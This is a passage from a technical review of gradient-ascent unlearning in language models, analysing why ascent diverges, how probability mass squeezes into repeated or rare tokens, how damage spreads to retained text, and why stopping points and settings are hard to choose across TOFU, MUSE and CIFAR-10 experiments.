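In *Stable Forgetting*, Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) explain the instability more formally, though their proofs support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. They argue that ascent makes both weights and gradients grow without limit in a network's feedforward layers, and that this growth causes the failures of gradient difference (GradDiff), which combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

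They begin with a lemma that if the loss goes to infinity, the logits must too. Write M for the largest gap between any other token's logit and the target's, and C for the number of possible outputs. The loss satisfies

```
M ≤ L ≤ log(1 + C exp(M))
```

so it cannot become infinite unless M does. This is sound, but it takes the divergence of the loss as given and does not prove that ascent will produce it in a deep network.

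Their main theorem concerns the last layer, where the logits are the product of an output matrix W and the activations a of the layer below. The logits can grow without limit only if W or a does. If a stays bounded, W must grow without limit, but its gradient stays bounded, at no more than √2 times the limit on the length of a. If a does not stay bounded, the gradient of W must become arbitrarily large at some steps, because its length is the length of a times that of the logit gradient, which does not vanish. The theorem does not establish that W also grows in this second case. In models that normalize the final hidden state, such as Llama, a stays bounded unless the scale parameters of the normalization step grow without limit.

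Another theorem in the appendix extends the result on growing gradients to earlier layers, but it needs more assumptions. The activations before the output layer must stay bounded, the logit gradient must keep a fixed share of its length along the direction that W amplifies most, and the layers in between must not erase any direction of the signal. Garg and colleagues call these conditions reasonable in practice. But in a network with equally wide layers and ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs, a single inactive unit in the last hidden layer violates the third condition. The proof also requires the amplification by the intermediate layers to stay above some fixed positive level, while the stated assumption only keeps it above zero at each step, so it could shrink as fast as W grows. All of these results are for plain feedforward classifiers, which lack the attention layers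 and residual connections of a language model.

Garg and colleagues ran GradDiff for 1,000 iterations on Phi-1.5, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The gradient norm in the feedforward layers reached about 100,000. The logit gradient of either loss term cannot exceed √2 per token, so growth on that scale has to come from the Jacobian. LoRA may contribute to this growth, because its weight update is the product of two trainable matrices, and the gradient of each one increases as the other grows. The run is therefore good evidence that gradients can explode when GradDiff is used with LoRA, but weaker evidence about plain ascent on all of a model's weights.

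Exploding gradients do not necessarily cause exploding steps either. Garg and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides out most of the growth before it reaches the weights. With the usual settings, one update moves a weight by no more than about seven times the learning rate, however fast the gradients grow. The large Jacobian can still do harm, because a step of ordinary size changes the logits by much more than it did at the start. In that case, the gradient norm is a better indicator of how sensitive the model has become than of how fast its weights are moving.

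### Linear divergence in logistic regression

Zhang and colleagues proved a rate of divergence for a model simple enough to have a fixed Jacobian. In binary logistic regression, each example has an input vector x and a label of 0 or 1, and the model has a single logit, the inner product of x with the weights θ. Stack the n forget-set inputs as the rows of a matrix X. Starting from weights θ₀, after t steps of gradient ascent with learning rate η,

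```
C₁ η t / √n  ≤  ‖X(θ_t − θ₀)‖  ≤  C₂ η t / √n
```

Because the constants C₁ and C₂ do not depend on t, the distance from the starting weights is proportional to the number of steps, from the first step onwards. For negative preference optimization, the paper's alternative to ascent, the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The theorem requires bounded starting weights, inputs whose lengths lie within fixed limits, and no more forget-set examples than input dimensions. The inputs must also be linearly independent and nearly orthogonal, with the inner product of any two at most a constant divided by n.

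The proof uses near-orthogonality to limit interference between examples. An ascent step on one example changes the logits of the others in proportion to their inner products with it. Under near-orthogonality, the other examples together can increase or reduce the push from an example's own gradient by at most half, so every logit moves in the intended direction at every step. The push from an example's own gradient is 1 − p, which starts above some positive constant and only increases, so each logit's total movement is roughly proportional to t. Without near-orthogonality this can fail, for example if two almost identical inputs had opposite labels. Ascent on one would then be close to descent on the other, and the two pushes would largely cancel.

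The linear rate is compatible with the slow start in the two-token example because C₁ depends on how confident the model is initially. If the initial push is only 1% of the maximum, C₁ can be very small. A run can then change slowly for a hundred steps and still stay within the two limits.

The distance in the theorem measures how far the model's logits on the forget set have moved, rather than how far its weights have moved, because multiplying the change in weights by X gives the change in those logits. It contains no term for the retain set, and the model can diverge on the forget set with no damage elsewhere. Every ascent step in this model adds some combination of the forget-set inputs to the weights, so the prediction for a new input orthogonal to all of them stays exactly the same however long the run continues.

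A language model does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its Jacobian changes during training, developers usually use AdamW instead of plain gradient steps, and tokens from the same passage share most of their context, so their internal representations are unlikely to be nearly orthogonal. There are also too many tokens to meet this last condition, since TOFU's 10% split contains roughly 15,000 and the final hidden state of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions. The theorem gives a precise reason to expect steady divergence in a simple case, but it does not prove that deep networks diverge at a linear rate or that they must collapse.

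In logistic regression, a penalty on large weights would give the objective an end point, because a squared penalty eventually outgrows a loss that grows linearly. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) analyses this case for ascent on the forget set combined with descent on the retain set, and shows that if the forget term is weighted heavily enough, the end point moves infinitely far from the retain-set solution as the penalty shrinks to zero. AdamW's weight decay acts similarly to such a penalty, but at common settings it is far too weak to matter. Zhang and colleagues used a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on TOFU, which shrinks each weight by one ten-millionth per step.

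Their synthetic experiment suggests that divergence does not depend on the theorem's strict conditions. They trained a logistic model on 128 fixed random features and then tried to make it forget 200 examples, more than the theorem allows. They chose a learning rate that would keep ascent stable for 2,000 steps. The model's predictions on the forget set came close to the retrained model's within 1,200 steps. Its predictions on the 1,000 retain-set examples, which used the same features, moved further and further from the retrained model's as the run continued.

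## How rising loss turns into gibberish and spreads to other text

Gradient ascent lowers the target token's probability, which raises the probability of other tokens. In long runs, models repeat one token or output noise, even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. This suggests that the probability doesn't go only to sensible alternatives, since the answers would then be different but readable. The softmax function explains how the distribution becomes distorted, but the account of how that distortion produces gibberish is partly inference.

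### Where the probability goes

Ren (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis based partly on joint work with Danica Sutherland. When training pushes down a token that is already unlikely, probability tends to concentrate on the token that is already most likely. This happens because an ascent step raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gets the largest boost.

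Consider an example with a vocabulary of four tokens and one step with η = 1. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by the exponential of its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products, which is 1.600.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |
| A | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.683 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.253 |
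| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.062 |

Ascent raised the logits of all three alternatives, but only A became more likely. Its probability rose by 0.083. Less than 0.008 of that came from the target, and the rest came from B and C, which ascent was not meant to suppress. After five such steps, A has a probability of 97%.

Two parts of this result hold for any starting probabilities and any step size: the target becomes less likely, and the likeliest alternative becomes more likely. To see why, write Δ_v for the change in token v's logit. Then

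```
p_new(v) = p(v) · exp(Δ_v) / S,   with S = Σ_u p(u) exp(Δ_u)
```

S is a weighted average of the exponentials. The target has the lowest Δ, so its exponential is below the average and its probability falls. The most likely alternative has the highest Δ, so its probability rises.

What happens to the other tokens depends on the distribution. With y as the target and p as its probability, a small step makes an alternative v more likely only if

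```
p(v) > Σ_{u≠y} p(u)² − p(1 − p)
```

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.448, which only A exceeds. When the target's probability is above 50%, the right-hand side is always negative, so every alternative gains. If the target starts at 0.90 and the alternatives at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, one step with η = 1 changes them to 0.886, 0.069, 0.034 and 0.011. A run on memorized text therefore starts by raising the probability of every alternative, and can lower some of them only after the target has fallen below 50%.

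According to Ren, squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens, when the target is less likely, and when the learning rate is higher. If all tokens start equally likely, there is no squeezing, and the other tokens gain probability equally. Language models usually concentrate their predictions on a few tokens, and ascent keeps lowering the probability of targets that are already very unlikely, so long runs meet the conditions for strong squeezing.

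The guarantees apply to one example, a plain gradient step and an output layer with fixed input features. In a language model, the layers below the output layer also change, each passage contains many targets, and AdamW rescales the updates. Ren's evidence from language models comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. Over eight epochs, the summed log-probability of the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63, while almost all the other responses tracked became less likely. This supports the squeezing account, but it is only indirect evidence about plain ascent because DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response.

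### From a fluent substitute to repeated tokens

Squeezing alone does not produce gibberish. The first result should be a fluent substitute, because the most likely alternative to a memorized word is usually another word that fits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that this is why some unlearned models still output facts they were supposed to forget. In one of their examples, a model was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), a less aggressive method related to gradient ascent. It no longer reproduced its original answer about which language an invented author writes in, but it still replied that she "mainly writes in English".

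The same account fits the trial by Yao and colleagues, in which the model kept giving harmful answers after it had almost no chance of producing the recorded ones. Its replies at that stage were mostly readable, with occasional fragments such as "thh". Li and colleagues tracked probabilities during ascent and also found that probability first moved to responses the model was already likely to give, before the model collapsed.

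Generation makes the damage worse because the model's output becomes part of its input. Suppose unlearning causes the model to generate an unsuitable token at 2% of positions. The chance that a 100-token reply contains none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. After the first unsuitable token, the context is unlike most training data, so later errors probably become more frequent than 2%. The forget-set loss does not capture this because it is computed using the real preceding tokens instead of the model's output.

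For the output to loop, a token must also remain the model's top choice after a long string of copies of itself. A model that always picks its top choice will then print that token until it reaches the length limit. Squeezing makes this more likely by concentrating probability on a single token at each position, but it does not explain why the same token would be the top choice at so many positions. Ren offers the link between squeezing and repeated phrases only as a plausible explanation.

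The outputs vary. Li and colleagues report that after ascent on TOFU's 10% split, Llama-3.2-1B answered a question about the professions of an invented author's parents by repeating the word "always". In the trial by Yao and colleagues, one harmful question got the reply "httpsbleacherbleacherin" after about 1,000 batches. Some answers to harmless questions stayed grammatical but made no sense. One wrongly identified a man called Aldrich as Lyndon B. Johnson, the 45th president of the United States.

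Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, quote the reply "at at." to a question about how fans could contact someone. They had GPT-4o rate the fluency of answers from 1 to 5. Even when they combined ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, the fluency of Llama-2-7B's answers fell from 4.88 to 1.03 for forgotten TOFU authors and from 4.99 to 2.05 for retained ones. The perplexity of the forget-set answers improved from 17.0 to 2.8 because repeated text is easy to predict, so low perplexity doesn't show that the output is still readable.

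Collapse can even look like good behaviour, such as admitting ignorance. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions about forgotten material. Some models trained with ascent-based methods chose it often, but they chose it about as often when the researchers replaced the text with "I like the weather in California". The rate dropped towards chance when the researchers varied the option's position, so the models had been responding to its position rather than its meaning.

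### Why the repeated token is sometimes a rare one

Gu and colleagues report that ascent-based methods tend to produce repeated rare tokens or symbols. This fits poorly with the squeezing account, which predicts that probability will collect on tokens that were already likely. Xu and colleagues instead propose a "probability seesaw", in which training suppresses the most likely tokens one after another until probability spreads over roughly random tokens. Li and colleagues attribute degenerate output to the inverse-confidence term and use squeezing only to explain the paraphrases. Jang and colleagues suggested earlier that ascent flattens the distribution. These accounts may describe different stages of a run, since ascent spreads probability while the target is still likely and can concentrate it later.

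*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* points out that, under softmax, a token's probability can fall either because its own logit goes down or because other logits go up. Gradient ascent might therefore also raise the loss by boosting a single rare token. Suppose that token has a probability of one in a million. Raising its logit by 20 lifts its probability to 99.8% and makes every other token about 486 times less likely, which adds 6.2 to the loss on each of them. If the weights changed so that this happened in every context, the loss would rise by about the same amount on almost the whole forget set and on nearly all other text.

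With plain gradient steps, ascent would produce such a change slowly, because each step raises a rare token's logit only slightly. AdamW largely removes this obstacle, because it can move the output weights of a rare token about as fast as those of a common one if their gradients keep the same sign. A token that never occurs in the forget set is never a target, so ascent only pushes its logit up. This would explain both the rare tokens and the spread to unrelated prompts, but it is inferred from the algebra, not measured.

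### How a step on one text changes the loss on another

A language model uses the same weights for every text, so an update meant for the forget set also changes its predictions elsewhere. How much it changes them depends on two gradients. Let g_F be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_D the gradient of the loss on some other dataset D. An ascent step moves the weights by η g_F. For a small step, the loss on D changes in proportion to how far the weights move along its own gradient:

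```
L_D(θ + η g_F) ≈ L_D(θ) + η g_F · g_D

change in L_D  ≈ η g_F · g_D = η ‖g_F‖ ‖g_D‖ cos φ
```

Here φ is the angle between the two gradients. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this approximation in *Confess What You Know* to study collateral damage. If the inner product is positive, unlearning raises the loss on D as well. If it is zero, the loss on D stays the same to a first approximation, and if it is negative, the loss on D falls. When D is the forget set, the expression becomes η‖g_F‖², the direct effect of ascent.

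The last form shows why damage can build up quickly. At the start, a model that has memorized both datasets has a small gradient on each, so their product is very small. As ascent proceeds, the forget-set gradient usually grows because the push on each target gets stronger. If the model also gets worse at predicting D, the gradient on D grows too, and the next step does more harm than the last. In a run by Yin and colleagues, the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps, and model utility was 0.000 at evaluation.

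The output layer gives a concrete case of how shared words connect two texts. Consider one position in a forget passage and another in an unrelated text, with final hidden states h₁ and h₂ and predicted distributions p₁ and p₂. If the actual next token is the same word y at both positions, the output layer contributes this amount to the inner product:

```
(h₁ · h₂) × [ (1 − p₁(y))(1 − p₂(y)) + Σ_{v≠y} p₁(v) p₂(v) ]
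```

The part in square brackets is never negative. So if the hidden states point in broadly similar directions, lowering the probability of "was" in a biography the model is being trained to forget also lowers it in the other text. The effect is small while the model predicts the word confidently in either place, and grows as the model becomes less certain in both. When the two positions have different next tokens, the contribution can be positive or negative.

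The rule is only an approximation for a single small step. Large steps add terms that depend on how the loss surface curves. With AdamW, the rescaled update replaces g_F in the formula, and it can point in a noticeably different direction. Adding up the effects over a run requires recomputing both gradients at every step, because they change as the weights move.

### Damage by training step and layer

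Wang and colleagues define the G-effect as the inner product of the gradient of an evaluation loss and the gradient of the objective that unlearning minimizes, which for ascent is the negated NLL. A negative G-effect means that the step raises the evaluation loss. They computed the G-effect for both the forget set and the remaining data in their 60-step run on TOFU.

The two curves had similar shapes and scales, with the value for the other data falling as the forget-set value fell to −350,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage to other data was similar to the effect on the forget set, or even greater. With an inner product of that size and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one plain gradient step would raise the loss by about 3.5, which is far too much for a small-step approximation to be reliable.

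The most extreme values came between steps 20 and 40, and both curves were closer to zero by the end. The G-effect measures the damage added at each step, so the smaller values late in the run mean only that the model was getting worse more slowly, not that it had recovered.

Wang and colleagues also split the measurement by layer. The first eleven layers had much larger values than the middle and deep layers, while the input embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that ascent mainly distorts general knowledge held in the early layers and does less harm to context-specific knowledge in later ones.

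The measurement supports only part of that interpretation. The inner product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. Early layers may have high values only because their gradients are longer, since a change there passes through every later layer. Showing that forgetting and general ability overlap more in the early layers would require comparing the angles. Finding which layers matter most in practice would also require restoring or freezing some of them in experiments.

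### When the forget set does not match what the model knows

A person who asks a developer to remove their data usually cannot tell which details the model has memorized, so their request may leave out some memorized facts and include others the model never learned. Kim and colleagues tested both cases with plain ascent on 20 of TOFU's invented authors, using three groups of five question-answer pairs for each author. The model had trained on two groups, but the forget set included only one of them. The third group contained facts the model had never seen, which the researchers added to the forget set in a second run.

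The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Questions | Before | Forget set of memorized facts only | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized, in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Memorized, left out of the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

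In the first run, ascent damaged the facts left out of the forget set little more than it damaged facts about other authors. It suppressed the answers in the forget set and weakened everything else about equally, rather than removing what the model knew about a person. To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues subtracted the estimated rise in retain-set loss from the rise in loss on each group of facts. The remainder grew sharply for facts in the forget set and stayed near zero for the omitted ones.

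Adding facts that the model had never learned barely improved forgetting, but it cut the retain-set probability from 0.658 to 0.412. Part of the reason is that the update is weak on a memorized answer but can be strong from the first step on an unfamiliar one. The update's direction also matters. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient on never-learned facts had a much larger inner product with the retain-set gradient than the gradient on memorized facts did. They argue that such an update has no specific memory to erase, so it affects abilities that the model uses for other answers.

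The size of the difference may be misleading for two reasons. The second run used twice as many question-answer pairs, and the table has no run with the same number of memorized pairs to compare it with. The results for the real authors also depend on the measure. The probability of the correct answer fell to 0.004, but the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.750, close to the 0.776 in the first run.

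A comparison of larger forget sets points the same way. Kim and colleagues built three without using the original training data:

| How they built the forget set | Share never learned | Cosine with the retain-set gradient | Rise in retain-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model recalls facts freely | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
| The target model writes text about the person | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
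| CONFS, the paper's own method | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The cosine was computed for the never-learned part of each set. It depends only on direction, so longer gradients cannot explain why it was so much higher for the first set. The three sets also differ in other ways, including the wording of their questions, so the pattern cannot be attributed to unfamiliar facts alone.

Ascent damages other text even when the forget set matches the model's knowledge. Kim and colleagues ran ascent on TOFU's original 10% forget set, which contains exactly the pairs that the model trained on. The probability of forget-set answers fell from 0.990 to 0.303, and that of retain-set answers fell almost as far, from 0.989 to 0.331. This weakens the paper's claim that the problem comes from badly chosen targets rather than from the optimization.

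CONFS did better by this measure, with 0.372 on the forget set and 0.621 on the retain set. It prompts the model for information about a person, breaks the replies into single facts and turns each fact into a question. This may help because the resulting answers contain less of the ordinary language found in full TOFU answers, though Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation separately.

### Common words and informative words

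One of TOFU's answers begins "Takashi Nakamura's father worked as a mechanic while his mother was a florist". The question is about the parents' professions, so only "mechanic" and "florist" answer it. Standard gradient ascent raises the loss on all thirteen words, so it also lowers the probability of "worked as a" and "his mother was", which the model needs to describe other people.

*Unlearning What Matters* (2026) formalizes this difference by writing the gradient of an answer as a sum over its tokens. Some tokens contribute to a direction in weight space that removes the knowledge, and the paper assumes that the rest mainly add noise that interferes with retention. "Noise" may understate the problem, because random errors from different answers would partly cancel, while the same function words and sentence patterns recur across answers. Their gradients can reinforce one another and are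 likely to overlap with the gradients of retained text that uses the same patterns.

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* tests the distinction by dividing the words in each forget-set answer into "unwanted words" and "general words". In one version, GPT-4 makes the division. In another, each word is hidden in turn, and it counts as general if DistilBERT, a smaller language model, can predict it from the surrounding text. Restricting the unlearning loss to the unwanted words usually preserved more utility at a similar level of forgetting, for plain ascent as well as for other methods.

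On TOFU's 5% split, applying NPO to whole answers reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11, a drop of 86%. Applying it only to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74%. The loss on the general words also rose, even though the objective no longer included them.

Leaving out common words prevented only a small part of the loss in utility, so most of the harm probably came through the weights that all words share, rather than from the direct push on common words. This evidence comes from NPO and is less direct for plain ascent, because NPO weakens its push on examples that the model has already forgotten. Plain ascent does not, so suppressing even a few informative words for long enough could do at least as much harm.

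## How a run unfolds and why the stopping point is hard to choose

Whether gradient ascent suppresses a text or ruins the model depends largely on when the run ends. On TOFU, the best stopping point can come after only six updates. It varies with the settings, the forget set and even the random seed. Finding it exactly usually requires a retrained model, but developers use unlearning to avoid retraining.

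### The course of a run on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran GA on all three TOFU splits with Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained for ten epochs (passes over the forget set), using AdamW and batches of 32 question-answer pairs. The learning rate rose to 10⁻⁵ during the first epoch and then declined linearly. They repeated each run with five random seeds and averaged the scores.

On the 1% split, GA's forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell steeply. Forget quality under gradient difference peaked at the same update and also fell, so ordinary training on the retain set did not delay the decline. On the 5% split, GA's model utility quickly dropped to zero. The model's predictions on questions about the real world quickly diverged from the original model's, and its answers then became gibberish.

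Forget quality falls again because it measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained model. Before unlearning, the model favours the true answers much more strongly than the retrained model does. Ascent narrows that gap but does not stop when the two models agree. If it continues until the model favours the true answers less than the retrained model does, the model fails the test just as it did when it favoured them more.

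On the 5% and 10% splits, forget quality rose and fell in the same way, but its peak stayed below 0.05, the level Zhang and colleagues treat as evidence of meaningful forgetting. Part of the difference from the 1% split may come from the measurement. They tested the 1% model after every update but the others only once per epoch, which is about every 6 updates on the 5% split and every 12 or 13 on the 10% split. A peak lasting two or three updates could fall between tests, so a better checkpoint may have existed between epochs. Averaging over seeds also lowers the peak if each seed reaches it at a different time, and the statistical test is stricter on larger splits.

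Developers can't assume that the best step to stop at in one run will also be best in a longer one, because the planned length changes the learning rate at every step. Ten epochs on the 5% split take about 62 updates, and by update 40 the learning rate has fallen to about 4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 7 × 10⁻⁶ at the same update in a run planned for 20 epochs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GA needs early stopping in practice, but the right time to stop varies from case to case with no discernible pattern.

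Other experiments also show abrupt falls. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tracked how well a model answered questions about the retain set during GA on the Harry Potter corpus in MUSE. Its score dropped to nearly zero after a certain number of steps. In the TOFU run by Yin and colleagues, where utility reached zero within tens of steps, the margin between the correct token and its strongest competitor also kept falling towards minus infinity. This margin is the correct token's log-probability minus the competitor's, so it is negative when the model prefers the competitor. A moderately negative margin may be appropriate for a forgotten fact, but GA keeps lowering it.

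### Runs that damaged the model without destroying it

In *H2DF*, Yao (2026) found milder damage in short runs with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This is not the Yao who led the 2023 experiments on harmful answers. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the forget set was TOFU's 5% split. Each run made 500 updates on batches of four, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and LoRA matrices of rank 8. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three seeds, and F1 again measures word overlap.

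| Model | Forget NLL | Retain NLL | Forget F1 | Retain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.004 | 0.997 | 0.441 | 0.446 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.595 ± 0.196 | 1.300 ± 0.190 | 0.310 ± 0.042 | 0.341 ± 0.054 |
| Gradient difference | 1.499 ± 0.043 | 1.162 ± 0.051 | 0.348 ± 0.026 | 0.389 ± 0.032 |

GA raised the retain loss by about half as much as the forget loss, and the model still gave partly correct answers. But its results varied about four times as much between seeds as those of gradient difference. Three seeds are too few to estimate the spread precisely, but they show the problem with a fixed number of steps, since the same 500 updates took one model noticeably further than another when only the seed differed.

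Yao's starting model may not be typical, because it had learned the invented authors only weakly and so there was less to remove. Its NLL of 1.004 corresponds to a probability of about 37% per token, whereas the TOFU models in Kim and colleagues' experiments began with answer probabilities near 99%.

On the MUSE news corpus, ascent raised the retain loss almost as much as the forget loss. After at most 50 updates on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the forget loss had risen by 1.29, from 0.576 to 1.865, and the retain loss by 1.26, from 0.761 to 2.018. An attack based on the loss could still tell forgotten articles from unseen ones, with an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.981 before the run. This is probably because the loss on unseen articles had also risen, which would leave the forgotten ones with an unusually low loss by comparison.

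### Collapse under repeated requests

A developer who receives deletion requests one at a time has to run ascent again on a model that earlier runs have already changed. Dou, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), using Project Gutenberg books in place of copyrighted ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten books, then removed one book per request. Each removal used one epoch of ascent with LoRA and a batch size of 2. The learning rate began at 10⁻⁵ and dropped to 10⁻⁶ after the fifth request for Llama and after the third for Mistral.

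The measures of general ability were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25, and MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10.

| Requests completed | Llama MMLU | Llama MT-Bench | Mistral MMLU | Mistral MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 8.18 | 0.61 | 7.46 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 8.17 | 0.60 | 6.59 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 8.17 | 0.60 | 4.03 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 7.80 | 0.61 | 3.91 |
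| 4 | 0.49 | 7.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 7.57 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 7.43 | not tested | not tested |

Llama lost most of its ability on MMLU while its conversation scores stayed fairly high. Mistral showed the opposite pattern for three requests, keeping its MMLU score while its conversation deteriorated, and then scored zero on everything after the fourth. The fourth request was the first to use a learning rate ten times lower, but Mistral was already badly damaged and the lower rate did not prevent its collapse.

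Despite its losses, Llama forgot very little. After the tenth request, the word overlap between its continuations and the book it had just unlearned was 0.256, compared with 0.267 before any unlearning. The original model scored 0.235 on books outside the forget set, so it had memorized little of the target books. Ascent therefore had few specific memories to suppress, but ordinary sentences that the model predicted poorly could still produce large updates. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that adding facts the model had not learned to a forget set mostly increases the damage to other text.

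Jang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that unlearning in successive chunks did little harm to GPT-Neo. One important difference is that they checked for forgetting during each chunk and moved on as soon as the chunk met their rule for being forgotten, while Dou and colleagues completed a full epoch on every book regardless of what the model still remembered. A book of 100,000 words makes roughly 650 excerpts of 200 tokens, or more than 300 updates at a batch size of 2. The checks cannot fully explain the different results, though, because OPT collapsed under the same chunk-by-chunk procedure in the later replication by Lee, Rim and colleagues.

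### How the settings interact

The table sets these runs beside one another. The GPT-Neo runs are those of Jang and colleagues.

| Run | Adapter | Peak learning rate | Batch size | Updates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, 32 passages | None reported | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 | about 11 | Little damage |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, 128 passages | None reported | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | 8 to 10 | Heavy damage in two of five runs |
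| Llama-2-7B-chat, TOFU 5% | None reported | 10⁻⁵ | 32 | about 62 | Collapse |
| Mistral-7B, four books | LoRA | 10⁻⁵, then 10⁻⁶ | 2 | hundreds for a typical novel | Collapse |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TOFU 5% | LoRA, rank 8 | 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 500 | Moderate, variable damage |

No single column in the table separates the runs that collapsed from those that were only damaged. The run with the highest learning rate and 500 updates did not collapse, while a run with a tenth of that rate and 62 updates did. This comparison is enough to rule out simple rules, but because the models, data and evaluations also differ, it doesn't show which setting mattered most.

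The most direct evidence on the learning rate comes from the sweep that Jang and colleagues used to choose 5 × 10⁻⁵. At each rate, they ran ten updates on 32 passages with the 1.3B GPT-Neo model, and they repeated the test with three random draws. Higher rates substantially reduced benchmark accuracy, while lower rates preserved it but did not reach the forgetting threshold within ten updates.

The fixed limit of ten updates makes this sweep hard to interpret. In the main experiment, the 1.3B model needed 13.8 updates on average even at the chosen rate. A lower rate might have reached the threshold after 30 or 100 updates with no more damage, but the sweep ended too early to test this.

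Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates moves the weights about equally far. For small steps, the loss on the forget set and the loss on other text both rise in proportion to the step size, so a lower rate does not by itself make ascent more selective. Its main benefit is that the developer can choose the stopping point much more precisely. In the earlier two-token example, an unlikely target loses nine tenths of its remaining probability in 2.3 steps at η = 0.5 and in about 23 steps at η = 0.05. Smaller steps also avoid the extra, less predictable damage caused by the curvature of the loss. They take more computing time, but the increase is modest for ascent because each update takes only seconds.

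Batch size determines how many updates an epoch contains. Ten epochs meant 10 updates in the sweep, about 62 in the TOFU runs on Llama-2 and 500 in those on Qwen. With AdamW, steps don't shrink in proportion to batch size, so the extra updates can move the model much further in the same number of epochs. This may be why Jang and colleagues found that batches smaller than the forget set harmed general ability.

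A larger forget set can do more damage even with fewer updates. On the 1.3B model, unlearning 32 passages took 13.8 updates on average and left benchmark accuracy at 49.7%. Unlearning 128 passages took 7.4 updates and left accuracy at 44.1%. A likely explanation is that the parts of the gradient specific to each passage partly cancel in a larger batch, while the parts that reflect common words and sentence patterns add up, so each update does more damage to general language ability. Jang and colleagues did not measure the gradients, so this is a guess.

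Low-rank training limits which changes the weights can make, but those changes can still be harmful. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Yet Dou and colleagues destroyed Mistral with LoRA, and Garg and colleagues saw gradients explode with it. A LoRA learning rate is also not directly comparable with an ordinary one, because it applies to two small matrices whose product changes the weights. None of the runs in the table compared the two kinds of update with everything else equal, so they can't show how much the choice between them matters.

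### A full grid of settings on image classifiers

Image classifiers are small enough for researchers to test many settings and compare each one with actual retrained models. *Ascent Fails to Forget* does this for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. It tests plain ascent at 35 settings, combining seven learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻² with five run lengths from one to ten epochs. It applies these settings to nine forget sets of 10 to 500 images, of which three are random and six contain images chosen for their strong influence on the model's predictions.

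Its measure of success is KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. A classifier's margin on an image is a measure of how strongly it favours the correct label over the others. Training involves randomness, so two models trained on the same data can have different margins on the same image. KLoM therefore compares distributions:

```
for each image x:
    U(x) = margins on x from 100 unlearned models
    R(x) = margins on x from 100 retrained models
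    KLoM(x) = KL divergence between the distributions of U(x) and R(x)
score for a set of images = 95th percentile of KLoM(x)
```

A score of zero means perfect unlearning. Taking the 95th percentile means a method scores well only if it matches the retrained models on nearly every image. The test also needs many models. With only 20 or 50 of each kind, the original and retrained models seemed to differ even on retained images, where they should agree. The distributions became stable with more than 80.

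Most settings either left the model close to where it started or broke it. For one set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For a random set, some runs brought the model closer to the retrained models on the forget set but did significant damage elsewhere. A variant that followed the ascent steps in each epoch with descent on the retain set succeeded in some runs on another set, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining.

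Plain ascent looked most successful on ten random images, where some runs appeared to unlearn without breaking the model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* calls this an illusion, because someone had to use the KLoM scores to choose the learning rate and stopping point. Computing those scores requires models retrained without the images. A developer handling a real deletion request doesn't have such models, and could use one instead of unlearning if they did.

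Searching a large grid also makes chance successes more likely. If each of 35 settings had an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, there would be an 83% chance that at least one passed. Related settings are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but reporting the best run's score on the same test used to choose it still overstates how well the method works. The study therefore reports every run.

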